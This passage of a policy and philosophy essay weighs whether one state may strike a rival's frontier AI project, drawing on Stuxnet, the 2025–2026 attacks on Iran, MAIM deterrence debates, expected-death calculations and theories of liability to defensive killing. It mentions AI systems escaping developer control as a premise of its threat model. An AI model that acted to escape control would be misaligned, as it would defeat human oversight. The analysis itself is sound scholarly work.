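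The physicist David Albright and two colleagues estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. They relied on reports from IAEA inspectors, who visited Natanz regularly and could see that Iran had replaced many machines. American officials told Sanger that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka reviewed the same inspection data in 2013 and thought the effect had been small, because Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising. The officials were judging their own operation, and the inspection data fit Barzashka's reading better, although Iran might have expanded faster without the sabotage.

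George Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Academy, argued that Stuxnet was a rare example of justified preventive force because it targeted a single illegal programme, came after diplomacy had failed, and killed nobody. According to Sanger, American officials also hoped that it would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. If it did, it may have replaced a far more harmful act. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual nonetheless considered Stuxnet a use of force, though they disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

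The harm from Stuxnet extended beyond Natanz. It spread to tens of thousands of other computers, mostly without damaging them, and Iran invested in hackers of its own. In 2012 a cyberattack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Defenders of Stuxnet who consider only the damaged centrifuges and the absence of deaths overlook these wider effects.

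### The strikes on Iran of June 2025

In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted much closer inspection and a 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then went well beyond the limit.

By mid-2025, the IAEA knew much more about Iran's uranium than about its intentions. On 9 June, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s (IAEA, 2025). He said Iran had not credibly explained uranium particles at three sites and had tried to clean up the sites. Three days later, the board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement.

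But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasises that the agency also found "no credible indications" of a current undeclared programme of that kind. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* rejects the implied reassurance and holds that Iran continued its weapons work after 2003, on a smaller scale and with better disguise. By contrast, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* from Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna treats the absence of evidence of military diversion as confirmation that the programme was peaceful.

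Nobody disputed that Iran had the uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. By the IAEA yardstick given in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, that was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

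Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the board's finding. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had begun to turn its uranium into weapons and could have one within months. In March, however, the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel struck nuclear sites, commanders and nuclear scientists, and Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June without authorisation from Congress, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

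President Trump declared the programme "obliterated", but a leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The strikes destroyed much of the machinery, and in November 2025 the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iranian officials said they had stopped enriching because of the damage. It also reported that the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, the material that had most alarmed the attackers, had probably survived.

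They also lost sight of that material. Before the strikes, inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The inspectors stopped work when the bombing started and soon left Iran for their own safety. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September but renounced them in November.

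The Security Council met several times, but the United States could have vetoed any resolution criticizing itself or Israel. The leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while many Arab and Muslim governments condemned its attack. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, argued that Israel's attack was illegal because there was no evidence that Iran had decided to use a nuclear weapon, which it did not yet have. Israel's defenders replied that the two states were already fighting, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and had supplied weapons to groups that attacked it. If so, Israel did not need to justify its attack as preventive, but it still had to show that the strikes were necessary and proportionate.

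Some just war theorists would judge Israel less strictly. David Luban argued in 2004 that preventive war can be justified against a state that combines militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and growing power to do harm. Israelis could make a serious case that Iran met all four conditions. But inspectors were in Iran, and Grossi had told the board that he was consulting closely with Iran and the United States to support their negotiations, so it is hard to accept that Israel had run out of alternatives.

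### The war that began in February 2026

Eight months later, the United States and Israel attacked again, with much less information. The IAEA was relying only on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles moving around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency had no evidence that Iran was building a weapon. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi advising on verification, and the bombing began on 28 February.

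Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive. Trump said the aim was to change Iran's regime, and cited the regime's support for armed groups, its killing of protesters and the danger of a nuclear weapon. Shortly before the war, he had also said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, which is hard to reconcile with his claim to have obliterated it.

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The IAEA later used satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy water plant. One attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Arab states that host American forces, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil travels. After talks failed in April, the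 United States began to blockade Iranian ports. KIOS's *U.S. military to block ships from Iran's ports after peace talks fail* (2026) reports that Britain refused to take part and that oil rose above $102 a barrel.

The heaviest fighting wound down in April, and a memorandum in June was meant to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed in July. By 4 December 2026, American forces had turned back at least 163 ships, and tankers were still coming under attack, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump had recently said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. The US Department of Defense put its own military costs at $48.3 billion.

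Nobody can yet say how far the war has delayed an Iranian bomb. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. But in November his agency still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that attacking a country as advanced as Iran could speed up its pursuit of a weapon. There is no public evidence that the war has done so, though inspectors who are shut out would be unlikely to find any.

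Governments disagree about who is to blame for the loss of inspections. France, Germany, Britain and the United States say in a statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that Iran must admit inspectors whatever the circumstances. The IAEA also says that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend its obligations. Iran says it has no duty to submit to full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Whoever is to blame, the attackers could have foreseen that a bombed country would refuse inspectors, so they should count the loss of inspections as a harm of the bombing.

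In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. When Grossi addressed the Council in October, Russia and China voted against even putting the matter on the agenda, Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports. The UN secretary-general and many governments had condemned the original attack, but the Council condemned only Iran's strikes on its Gulf neighbours.

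Defenders of the war can point out that Iran had enough uranium for ten bombs, had shut out the inspectors, and had killed thousands of its own protesters. These charges are grave, but the killing of protesters is a reason for humanitarian intervention, not for force to prevent a nuclear attack, and each aim would have to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality separately. Killing a head of state and trying to overthrow his government go far beyond what is needed to disable a uranium plant. The war also fails the test of last resort more plainly than the 2025 strikes did, because the attackers bombed Iran two days after a round of talks.

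### How far an AI project resembles a nuclear programme

Israel could destroy Iraq's best route to plutonium by hitting one reactor, which Iraq could not replace without a foreign supplier. The leading AI companies, by contrast, use many data centres and can rent space in others. Iran is a closer comparison because it had 22 declared nuclear facilities and an enrichment plant whose exact location it never gave the inspectors. After two rounds of bombing, its enriched uranium was still unaccounted for.

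Iran needed years to produce its stockpile of enriched uranium and would have struggled to replace it if a strike had destroyed it. A trained AI model, however, is a computer file, so its developers can keep copies in several countries. They also need much less compute to run the model than they needed to train it. A strike after training may therefore destroy the chips but leave the dangerous system intact.

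Walzer's argument about Osirak can be extended to AI models because they can be copied. Israel had to bomb the reactor before it contained radioactive fuel, and State A would have to bomb the data centre before the model could be copied elsewhere. But Begin knew roughly what the finished reactor would be able to do, and A has no comparable knowledge of B's unfinished system.

Iraq, Syria and Iran had also promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and an independent agency could check whether they were keeping that promise. In Iran, it could report the size of the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram and compare the enrichment level with the 90% that a weapon needs. B has made no such promise about AI. No inspectors have visited its data centre, and nobody has agreed on a measurement that would separate a safe system from a dangerous one. Even after decades of inspections, governments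 still argue over what Iran intended, so A's claim to know what B's system would do deserves much more doubt.

Reactors and centrifuges also have peaceful uses, which is why the Security Council affirmed Iraq's right to nuclear technology while condemning the attack on its reactor. Uranium enriched to 60% has few such uses, so Iran struggled to explain why it had so much. The chips that train a frontier model can also run medical research, banking or translation, and the model itself may do all three. If A destroyed the chips, it would also stop a great deal of work that had nothing to do with the danger.

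None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States do. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. China tested a bomb in 1964, and no nuclear war followed. One lucky outcome doesn't prove that restraint is always right, but anyone who cites Osirak as a precedent for attacking a great power's AI project should also cite this case, in which a government faced the same kind of choice.

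The comparison does favour preventive force in one respect. A state that fails to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons can still deter the rival from using them, as the nuclear powers have done with one another since 1949. Deterrence would be useless against an AI system that had escaped its developers. If loss of control were likely enough, and if a strike would prevent it, A would have a better reason to use force than Israel had in 1981, but A can't use the nuclear cases to show that either condition holds.

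### The lessons that carry over

Iraq's scientists kept their knowledge after the raid on Osirak, and Saddam gave them more money. Bombing a data centre would not erase engineers' knowledge of how to train models either. Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that an attack is most likely to backfire against a state that has already mastered the technology. American and Chinese AI developers have done so. Her evidence comes from very few cases, but advocates of a strike have no better evidence that it would discourage the target.

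An attack is also likely to drive the work into hiding. For AI this could make the danger worse, since some companies now publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. If A bombed the project in B, B's government might well take it over, move it to a secret site and hurry to finish before the next attack. Outsiders would then learn less about the system, and the engineers would have less time for safety tests, which would make an accident more likely. A might accept that risk if it mainly wanted to delay a rival's bid for domination, but the attack would be self-defeating if its purpose was to prevent an accident.

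The Iranian strikes may also discourage other states from accepting inspectors. Both attacks followed critical IAEA findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for bombing. In November 2026 the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that this could turn inspectors into American informants. The IAEA did not ask for the strikes, and Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. But after what happened to Iran, a government deciding whether to open its data centres to foreign inspectors will want some assurance that an unfavourable report would lead to negotiations or penalties rather than an attack.

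In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer accepts that strikes can buy time but argues that an attacker must also address the target's reasons for wanting a weapon. She points to the years from 1994 to 2000, when North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for aid. That arrangement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. But under the 2015 agreement, Iran shipped out or diluted nearly all its enriched uranium and took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use, and inspectors confirmed both. Neither Stuxnet nor the later bombing achieved this. Before anyone approves a strike meant to buy time, A's government should have to say what it would do with the time and why it could not do the same thing without the strike.

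## Whether force would work, and whether the harm would be proportionate

A strike by State A to buy time must meet three of the traditional criteria for war: a reasonable prospect of success, necessity and proportionality. State A cannot judge any of them without estimating how long the strike would delay State B's project.

### How long a strike would delay a rival

A quantitative model from 2026 simulates destroying American or Chinese compute and estimates that this would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In its simulations, attacks in the final year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years.

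The model starts from the amount of effective compute a developer would need to build a superintelligence. Effective compute reflects better software as well as more chips. If a new algorithm needs half as much computation to reach the same performance, it doubles the effective compute of every chip. The model forecasts how quickly each country will add chips and improve its software, assuming that software improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. It then removes a share of one country's chips and calculates how much later that country reaches the required effective compute.

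Even losing 90% of its existing chips would not by itself delay a country for long, because on current trends the industry adds more compute each year than the year before. Software improvements would also survive an attack, and they reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

A government could recover faster by pooling the chips that survived. Normally, several companies split a country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. In one version of the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving compute to the leading developer, which uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium-sized attack. After a smaller attack, it can leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had without the attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose the leading developer has 20% of the country's compute and an attack destroys 70% of the total. The developer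 would then receive 90% of the remaining 30%, which is 27% of the original total and more than the 20% it had before.

The model could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned pace whatever the cost, but investors might refuse to fund data centres that a foreign state was likely to bomb. On the other hand, it assumes that the attack destroys its targets, and a real attack could fail. The estimates also depend on AI speeding up AI research. If it doesn't, chips will matter more and a strike will delay B for longer, but superintelligence will also be further away, so A will have more time to try other measures.

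A believes that B is within a year of superintelligence, so the three-year ceiling applies. But in the model, a delay of several years requires attacks on dozens of sites, and A is considering a strike on one data centre. That might set B back by a few months, or by less if the developers can use chips elsewhere. An attack large enough to delay B by years would be a war, and A would have to justify it as a war.

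A could gain more time by attacking earlier, before B had installed most of the chips it needs, but A's evidence of danger would then be even weaker.

### What the delay would be worth

A delay averts a disaster only if someone uses the time well. If A fears domination, it could use the time to catch up, but then it would also be racing towards superintelligence and could lose control of its own system. If A fears an accident, it needs researchers to learn how to control such systems, or diplomats to agree on rules for building them.

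Safety researchers may not learn much during a delay caused by a strike. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report an argument, common among those who want to race, that safety research advances mainly by studying the newest systems and using them as research assistants. If so, a strike that delayed those systems would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still oppose racing, because a developer in a hurry sacrifices some safety for speed. A delay would help diplomats more than researchers, since diplomats don't need a more powerful model to negotiate inspections.

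But negotiations would be harder after an attack. B's government would have new reason to distrust A and to want a system powerful enough to protect it from another strike. After the Osirak raid, Iraq used the delay to pursue a larger and better hidden programme. A strike is therefore less likely, perhaps much less likely, to avert a disaster than to cause a delay.

### Which states would be likeliest to attack

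In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the factors that push states towards preventive war and apply them to three scenarios for AGI. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND, the American research institute, published a version of the study with the same conclusions as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

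Under their forecast, the attacker is more likely to be a state protecting its lead than the endangered state that MAIM's proponents describe, which weakens the moral case for preventive force.

A state that had fallen behind would also be less likely to succeed. According to the 2026 model, a Chinese attack on American compute would have to destroy much more than an American attack on Chinese compute, and China's armed forces are less able than America's to operate far from home. If the United States then responded in proportion, China would probably end up further behind than it started.

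Leaders' beliefs about AI also affect the risk. The newsletter Import AI takes the RAND study to imply that officials who learn how powerful AI might become may be more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor remedy, because officials who knew little about AI would be easier to frighten with a bad briefing. According to RAND's summary, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may increase the pressure to act, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is.

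### Whether rivals would believe the threat, and what they might do

Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt this because MAIM lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can usually see it coming, identify the attacker and retaliate. AI developers make progress in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war to a rival.

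A state might also be too afraid of retaliation to carry out a threat to attack a foreign AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects and make them harder to damage, although Wildeford and Delaney also call this strategy risky.

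RAND's Michael Mazarr raises similar doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. He also thinks the threat of attack would be dangerous, because each government would watch the other with something close to paranoia. He and two colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

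A threat can be both unconvincing and dangerous, because governments misjudge one another. B might dismiss A's threat as a bluff and carry on, even though A meant it.

A government that saw missiles hit its data centre might also mistake a limited strike for the start of a larger attack, not knowing whether its nuclear forces were next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a different danger from covert sabotage. A state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

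### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

In September 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Even without a doctrine of deterrence, they say, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack. MAIM would at least give those states agreed steps of escalation, talks about what each side will not tolerate, and ways to verify what the other is doing.

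They also propose a clearer line than "AGI", saying states should be most alarmed when a rival lets AI systems conduct AI research entirely on their own. They write that most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would give other states time to respond. They argue that a line can deter without being precise. Rivals seem to be deterred from highly destructive cyberattacks on American infrastructure, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

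That comparison supports their case less than it might. A government that causes a huge power cut knows it has done something hostile, but developers who gradually hand over more of their research work to AI systems may not think they have done anything to another country. They also have strong commercial reasons to continue.

Another problem, according to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a state may as well ignore the threat, since giving in means losing its AI programme and an attack would do much the same. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against such a state, which would have to spend money on protecting its project and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused to negotiate and protected its project anyway, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent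 intentions.

The last part of this answer is mistaken. A state that had already suffered sabotage would protect its data centres even if it only wanted to defend itself. If A took that protection as proof of aggression, it would repeat the error of the analysts who treated Iraq's denials as evidence of concealment.

Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that threatening sabotage can be a "proportionate and justifiable response" to a rival that is bidding for complete power. But making a threat usually does less harm than carrying it out, so a proportionate threat can commit a government to a disproportionate strike. Even if the claim were correct, it would not cover A's strike, because B's developers aren't bidding for complete power.

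Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive about agreements. A wary government is unlikely to halt its own project unless it can detect cheating by others and respond to it. Pressure may therefore lead both sides to accept inspections. That is a good argument for penalties, but they need not be military. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in 2015 while under economic sanctions, and a state could similarly lose access to chips or markets.

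### Less harmful means

A strike on B fails the necessity test if negotiation, reassurance or better defences would reduce the danger enough. Their success depends largely on whether the two states have any reason to cooperate.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) uses game theory to model the competition between the United States and China. The simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth but each state does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that both states share, such as misuse and loss of control.

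A small example shows why shared dangers matter. The middle column below gives the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the view that states should race. The last column gives the same payoffs minus an invented penalty of 2 points whenever either state races, because an accident would harm both.

| What the two states do | A's payoff if racing is safe | A's payoff if racing endangers both |
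|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |
| Only B races | 0 | −2 |

If racing is safe, A does better by racing whatever B does. If racing endangers both states, A does best by doing what B does. When B races, A gets 0 by racing and −2 by holding back. When B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. B faces the same choice. When racing is dangerous, then, each state needs assurance that the other is holding back, and inspections could provide it.

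The other state may not be racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they urge the United States to improve safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Attacking a slow competitor on the assumption that it is racing could provoke it to race.

A leading state could also reassure its rivals by showing restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises would help a little because breaking them would damage its reputation, but a state that could dominate everyone might no longer care about that. Its leaders might also be replaced, or absolute power might change them. Spending money to show good intentions works badly because an aggressive state would willingly spend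 the same amount to avoid an attack while it finished its system.

Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that the leading state would recover only if it kept its word. For example, it could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it threatened another country's survival. Even this might fail, because AI could make the state rich enough to afford the loss. A state could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, but developers can't yet make them do so reliably, and rivals would struggle to check for hidden systems.

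These obstacles are greatest if everyone is certain that one state will gain overwhelming power. In practice, a rival will be unsure whether such power is possible, whether the leading state will get it, and whether that state would use it to destroy the rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival gives each of these a 50% chance if the earlier ones are true. It then faces a 12.5% chance of being destroyed, by its own estimate. If restraint lowers the chance that the leading state would use its power this way to 20%, the overall chance falls to 5%, which might be low enough to keep the rival from attacking. Patell and Guest claim only that restraint deserves comparison with the other options, not that it is the best one.

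Restraint can ease a fear of domination, but it does nothing to prevent an accident, the danger that worries A most. Inspections and shared safety research would be more useful for preventing one.

Two RAND proposals aim to make a dangerous transition survivable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence about AI progress, and continued investment to avoid falling far behind. It also calls for protecting critical infrastructure and preparing society to recover from AI-related disasters.

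Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly gains an absolute advantage. If he is right, a lagging state will have time to adapt, and better defences are a good alternative to force. They are less adequate if progress is sudden. Rideout would also leave B's developers free to continue at the same speed. A population that can survive cyberattacks and epidemics might still be helpless against an escaped superintelligence.

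Measures that protect AI projects can conflict with measures that let rivals inspect them. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that nobody can destroy it in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see such hardening as an escalation. Hidden sites would also make an agreement harder to verify. Governments could reduce this conflict by protecting declared sites and letting inspectors in, but the inspectors might learn things that would help an attacker.

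A has not yet asked B for an inspection, offered to open one of its own data centres to inspectors in return, or proposed a limit that would apply to both. None of these alternatives is sure to work, but A cannot claim that a strike is necessary until it has tried them or can show that they would fail.

### Counting expected lives

Suppose A has tried the alternatives and they have failed. Whether a strike would be proportionate depends on how much harm it would probably prevent and how much it would probably cause. A can begin by multiplying each possible number of deaths by its probability.

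All the following figures are invented. One intelligence agency has flagged B's project, so the chance that it is dangerous is 80 in 260, or about 31%. A dangerous project has a 20% chance of killing everyone on Earth, about 8 billion people. The delay from a strike would avert that disaster 25% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is:

80/260 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 8 billion ≈ 123 million

The strike also has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills one billion people, an expected loss of 100 million lives. It passes the test by 23 million lives, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

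| Change to the assumptions | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123 million | 100 million | Passes |
| Delay averts the disaster 20% of the time | 98 million | 100 million | Fails |
| The risk of war is 13% | 123 million | 130 million | Fails |
| The strike also adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall risk of the disaster | 99 million | 100 million | Fails |
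| A second, independent agency flags the project, so the chance that it is dangerous is 64% | 256 million | 100 million | Passes |

Nobody can tell whether a delay would work 20% or 25% of the time. B's developers could easily raise the risk of disaster by 0.3 percentage points by hurrying to finish before another strike, and nobody could detect the increase. Better evidence about the project strengthens the case for force far more than these changes weaken it, which is another reason to seek an inspection first.

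A also has to compare the strike with its best alternative, not just with doing nothing. Suppose pressing B for an inspection has only a 5% chance of averting the disaster but carries no risk of war. That would save about 25 million lives in expectation, slightly more than the strike's net 23 million, so pressing for an inspection could be the better choice even though it is much less likely to avert the disaster.

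### Whether expected deaths are the right measure

Counting expected deaths gives equal weight to lives in every country and requires A to state its assumptions openly, so that others can challenge them. A also has to account for the chance that a strike would make no difference, not just the size of the disaster.

But the calculation gives a small chance of saving everyone the same weight as a certainty of saving 123 million people. In the original example, the strike has about a 1.5% chance of averting the disaster and a 10% chance of starting the war, so A would be more than six times as likely to cause the war as to prevent the disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI, and they call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. The war in this example would kill ten times that many.

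Many people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. If each death in the war counted twice, the total would rise to 200 million and the strike would be disproportionate. B's leaders would be at least partly responsible for their own decision to retaliate, but A would have foreseen the danger and accepted it on behalf of people in many countries who had no say.

The count also leaves out some losses. Domination might kill few people while depriving whole nations of self-government. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, whereas the survivors of a terrible war could have descendants. Someone who therefore gave extinction ten times the weight would approve the strike even if the delay averted the disaster only 3% of the time. But even a slight increase in extinction risk caused by the strike would also count ten times as heavily, so A would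 still have to judge which choice makes extinction less likely.

A should therefore require a wide margin before it calls a strike proportionate, and the original example doesn't have one. A strike that could not lead to a large war would be much more likely to be proportionate, but A could hardly rule out such a war if B had nuclear weapons.

A total in the millions also gives almost no weight to the engineers inside the data centre, whom A would knowingly kill even if everything went to plan. A few hundred deaths would not change any result in the table. B's engineers mean no harm, but the calculation would count their deaths the same way if they were plotting a massacre.

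## Whether developers who mean no harm may be harmed

Whether A would wrong B's engineers by killing them depends on whether they are liable to defensive harm. People are liable if they have lost their right not to be harmed when harming them is needed to avert a threat. The philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes liability from desert in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005). If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when his death would protect nobody, but someone who is liable still has a right not to be harmed pointlessly.

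If the engineers are liable to be harmed, A does not wrong them by harming them and owes their families nothing. Otherwise, A needs a lesser-evil justification, meaning it may harm them only if doing so averts far greater harm.

### The rival accounts

The legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan bases liability on culpability, or blameworthiness. A person is culpable if she intends an unjust harm, or knowingly or carelessly runs an unjustified risk of causing one. In the test case, a villain aims a gun at you and begins to pull the trigger, not knowing that the gun is empty. He cannot hurt you, but most people think you may shoot him if you reasonably believe the gun is loaded. On Ferzan's view, as McMahan reports it, the culpable attempt is enough to make him liable. Someone who is about to kill you through no fault of her own is not liable on a culpability account.

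McMahan thinks a person can be liable without being to blame. His main example is a driver who maintains her car and drives carefully. A freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by blowing it up. McMahan considers her liable because she chose to drive for her own purposes, knowing that driving carries a tiny risk of killing someone. The pedestrian imposed no comparable risk on her, so if one of them must die, it is fairer that she should. But the risk has to be foreseeable. If a villain has secretly rigged a man's phone so that making a call will set off a bomb, the caller is not liable, because he had no reason to think that making a call could kill someone.

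Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that you may kill someone in self-defense even if they are neither to blame nor responsible for the threat they pose. In her best-known case, a villain pushes a man off a cliff, and the falling man will crush you unless you kill him first. The man has not chosen anything, but Thomson holds that you may kill him because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed.

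Michael Otsuka rejected this in 1994. He argued that if a runaway trolley is about to hit you, you may not blow it up when the blast would kill a bystander next to it. The same holds if the person is trapped inside the trolley, because his location should make no moral difference. It is then hard to see why you may kill a man who is himself falling towards you. His argument applies only to people who are not responsible for the threat. Like McMahan, Otsuka thinks a responsible person can be liable without being to blame.

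On Jonathan Quong's account, a person is liable if her act would be permissible, given her evidence, only on the assumption that the people it endangers have no right against the harm. A frightened householder who attacks a harmless stranger who looks exactly like an escaped murderer is therefore liable, because the attack would be permissible, given his evidence, only if the stranger had lost the right not to be attacked. The conscientious driver is not liable, because people may drive carefully even though every pedestrian keeps that right. Quong still thinks the pedestrian may save himself, even though the driver has lost no right.

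McMahan holds in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* that a person escapes liability only if her act is justified given all the facts, including those she could not have known. In his view, acting on good evidence excuses her but does not protect her from liability.

### Four people at B's project

Suppose A is right that the project will lose control of its system unless someone stops it. The executive in charge has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. A researcher has studied the arguments and sincerely thinks the risk is negligible. A technician replaces faulty servers. A scientist works there because B's government ordered her to and would imprison her if she refused.

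| | Culpability (Ferzan) | Responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | Rights violation (Thomson) | Evidence (Quong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Liable, unless she reasonably believes her work lowers the overall risk | Liable, unless her work really does lower the overall risk | Liable if running the system counts as killing its victims | Liable, unless the evidence shows that her work lowers the overall risk |
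| Researcher | Not liable if her belief is reasonable | Liable to a slight degree | Liable if her part in running the system counts as killing | Not liable if the evidence supports her belief |
| Technician | Not liable | Not liable if she could not have foreseen the danger, and otherwise only barely | Probably not liable | Not liable if she has no good evidence of danger |
| Directed scientist | Not liable if the threat of prison excuses her | Liable to a slight degree if she had any real choice | Liable if her part in running the system counts as killing | Liable only if she has good evidence of danger |

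The executive has the weakest defence. She might say that if she stopped, someone less careful would build the system. If that is true, her work makes people safer and killing her would endanger them. If it is only a convenient excuse, she is knowingly exposing billions of people to a risk they never accepted. But her frankness should not count against her. If A targeted executives who admit the danger and spared those who deny it, executives would learn to deny it. Quong's test avoids this problem because it depends on the evidence, not on what an executive says she believes.

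The accounts disagree most about the researcher. Experts have warned publicly about loss of control, so she has reason to know of the risk, which makes her more like the conscientious driver than the caller with the rigged phone. She also exposes far more people to risk than any driver does. But McMahan concedes that most people have only weak or doubtful intuitions about the driver, and he uses his theory to settle the case. A government should be reluctant to kill someone based on a theory in the kind of case where intuition supports it least.

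McMahan also thinks that good motives do not decide whether someone may be harmed. He considers an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control on the way to an accident, and sees no clear distinction between her and someone driving to the cinema. An AI researcher who hopes to cure diseases would be in a similar position, but a colleague whose safety work actually reduced the danger would not, because she would be helping to defend against it.

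If A is wrong about the project, most of these answers change. On McMahan's 2005 account, exposing people to a risk is not enough to make someone liable. If two people are driving carefully and one car swerves at the other, only the driver of the swerving car is liable, although both took the same risk by driving. On the invented figures for A's strike, B's project has only about a 6% chance of killing everyone. If liability depends on whether the disaster would have happened, there is about a 94% chance that nobody in the building is liable.

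### People who have not yet done wrong

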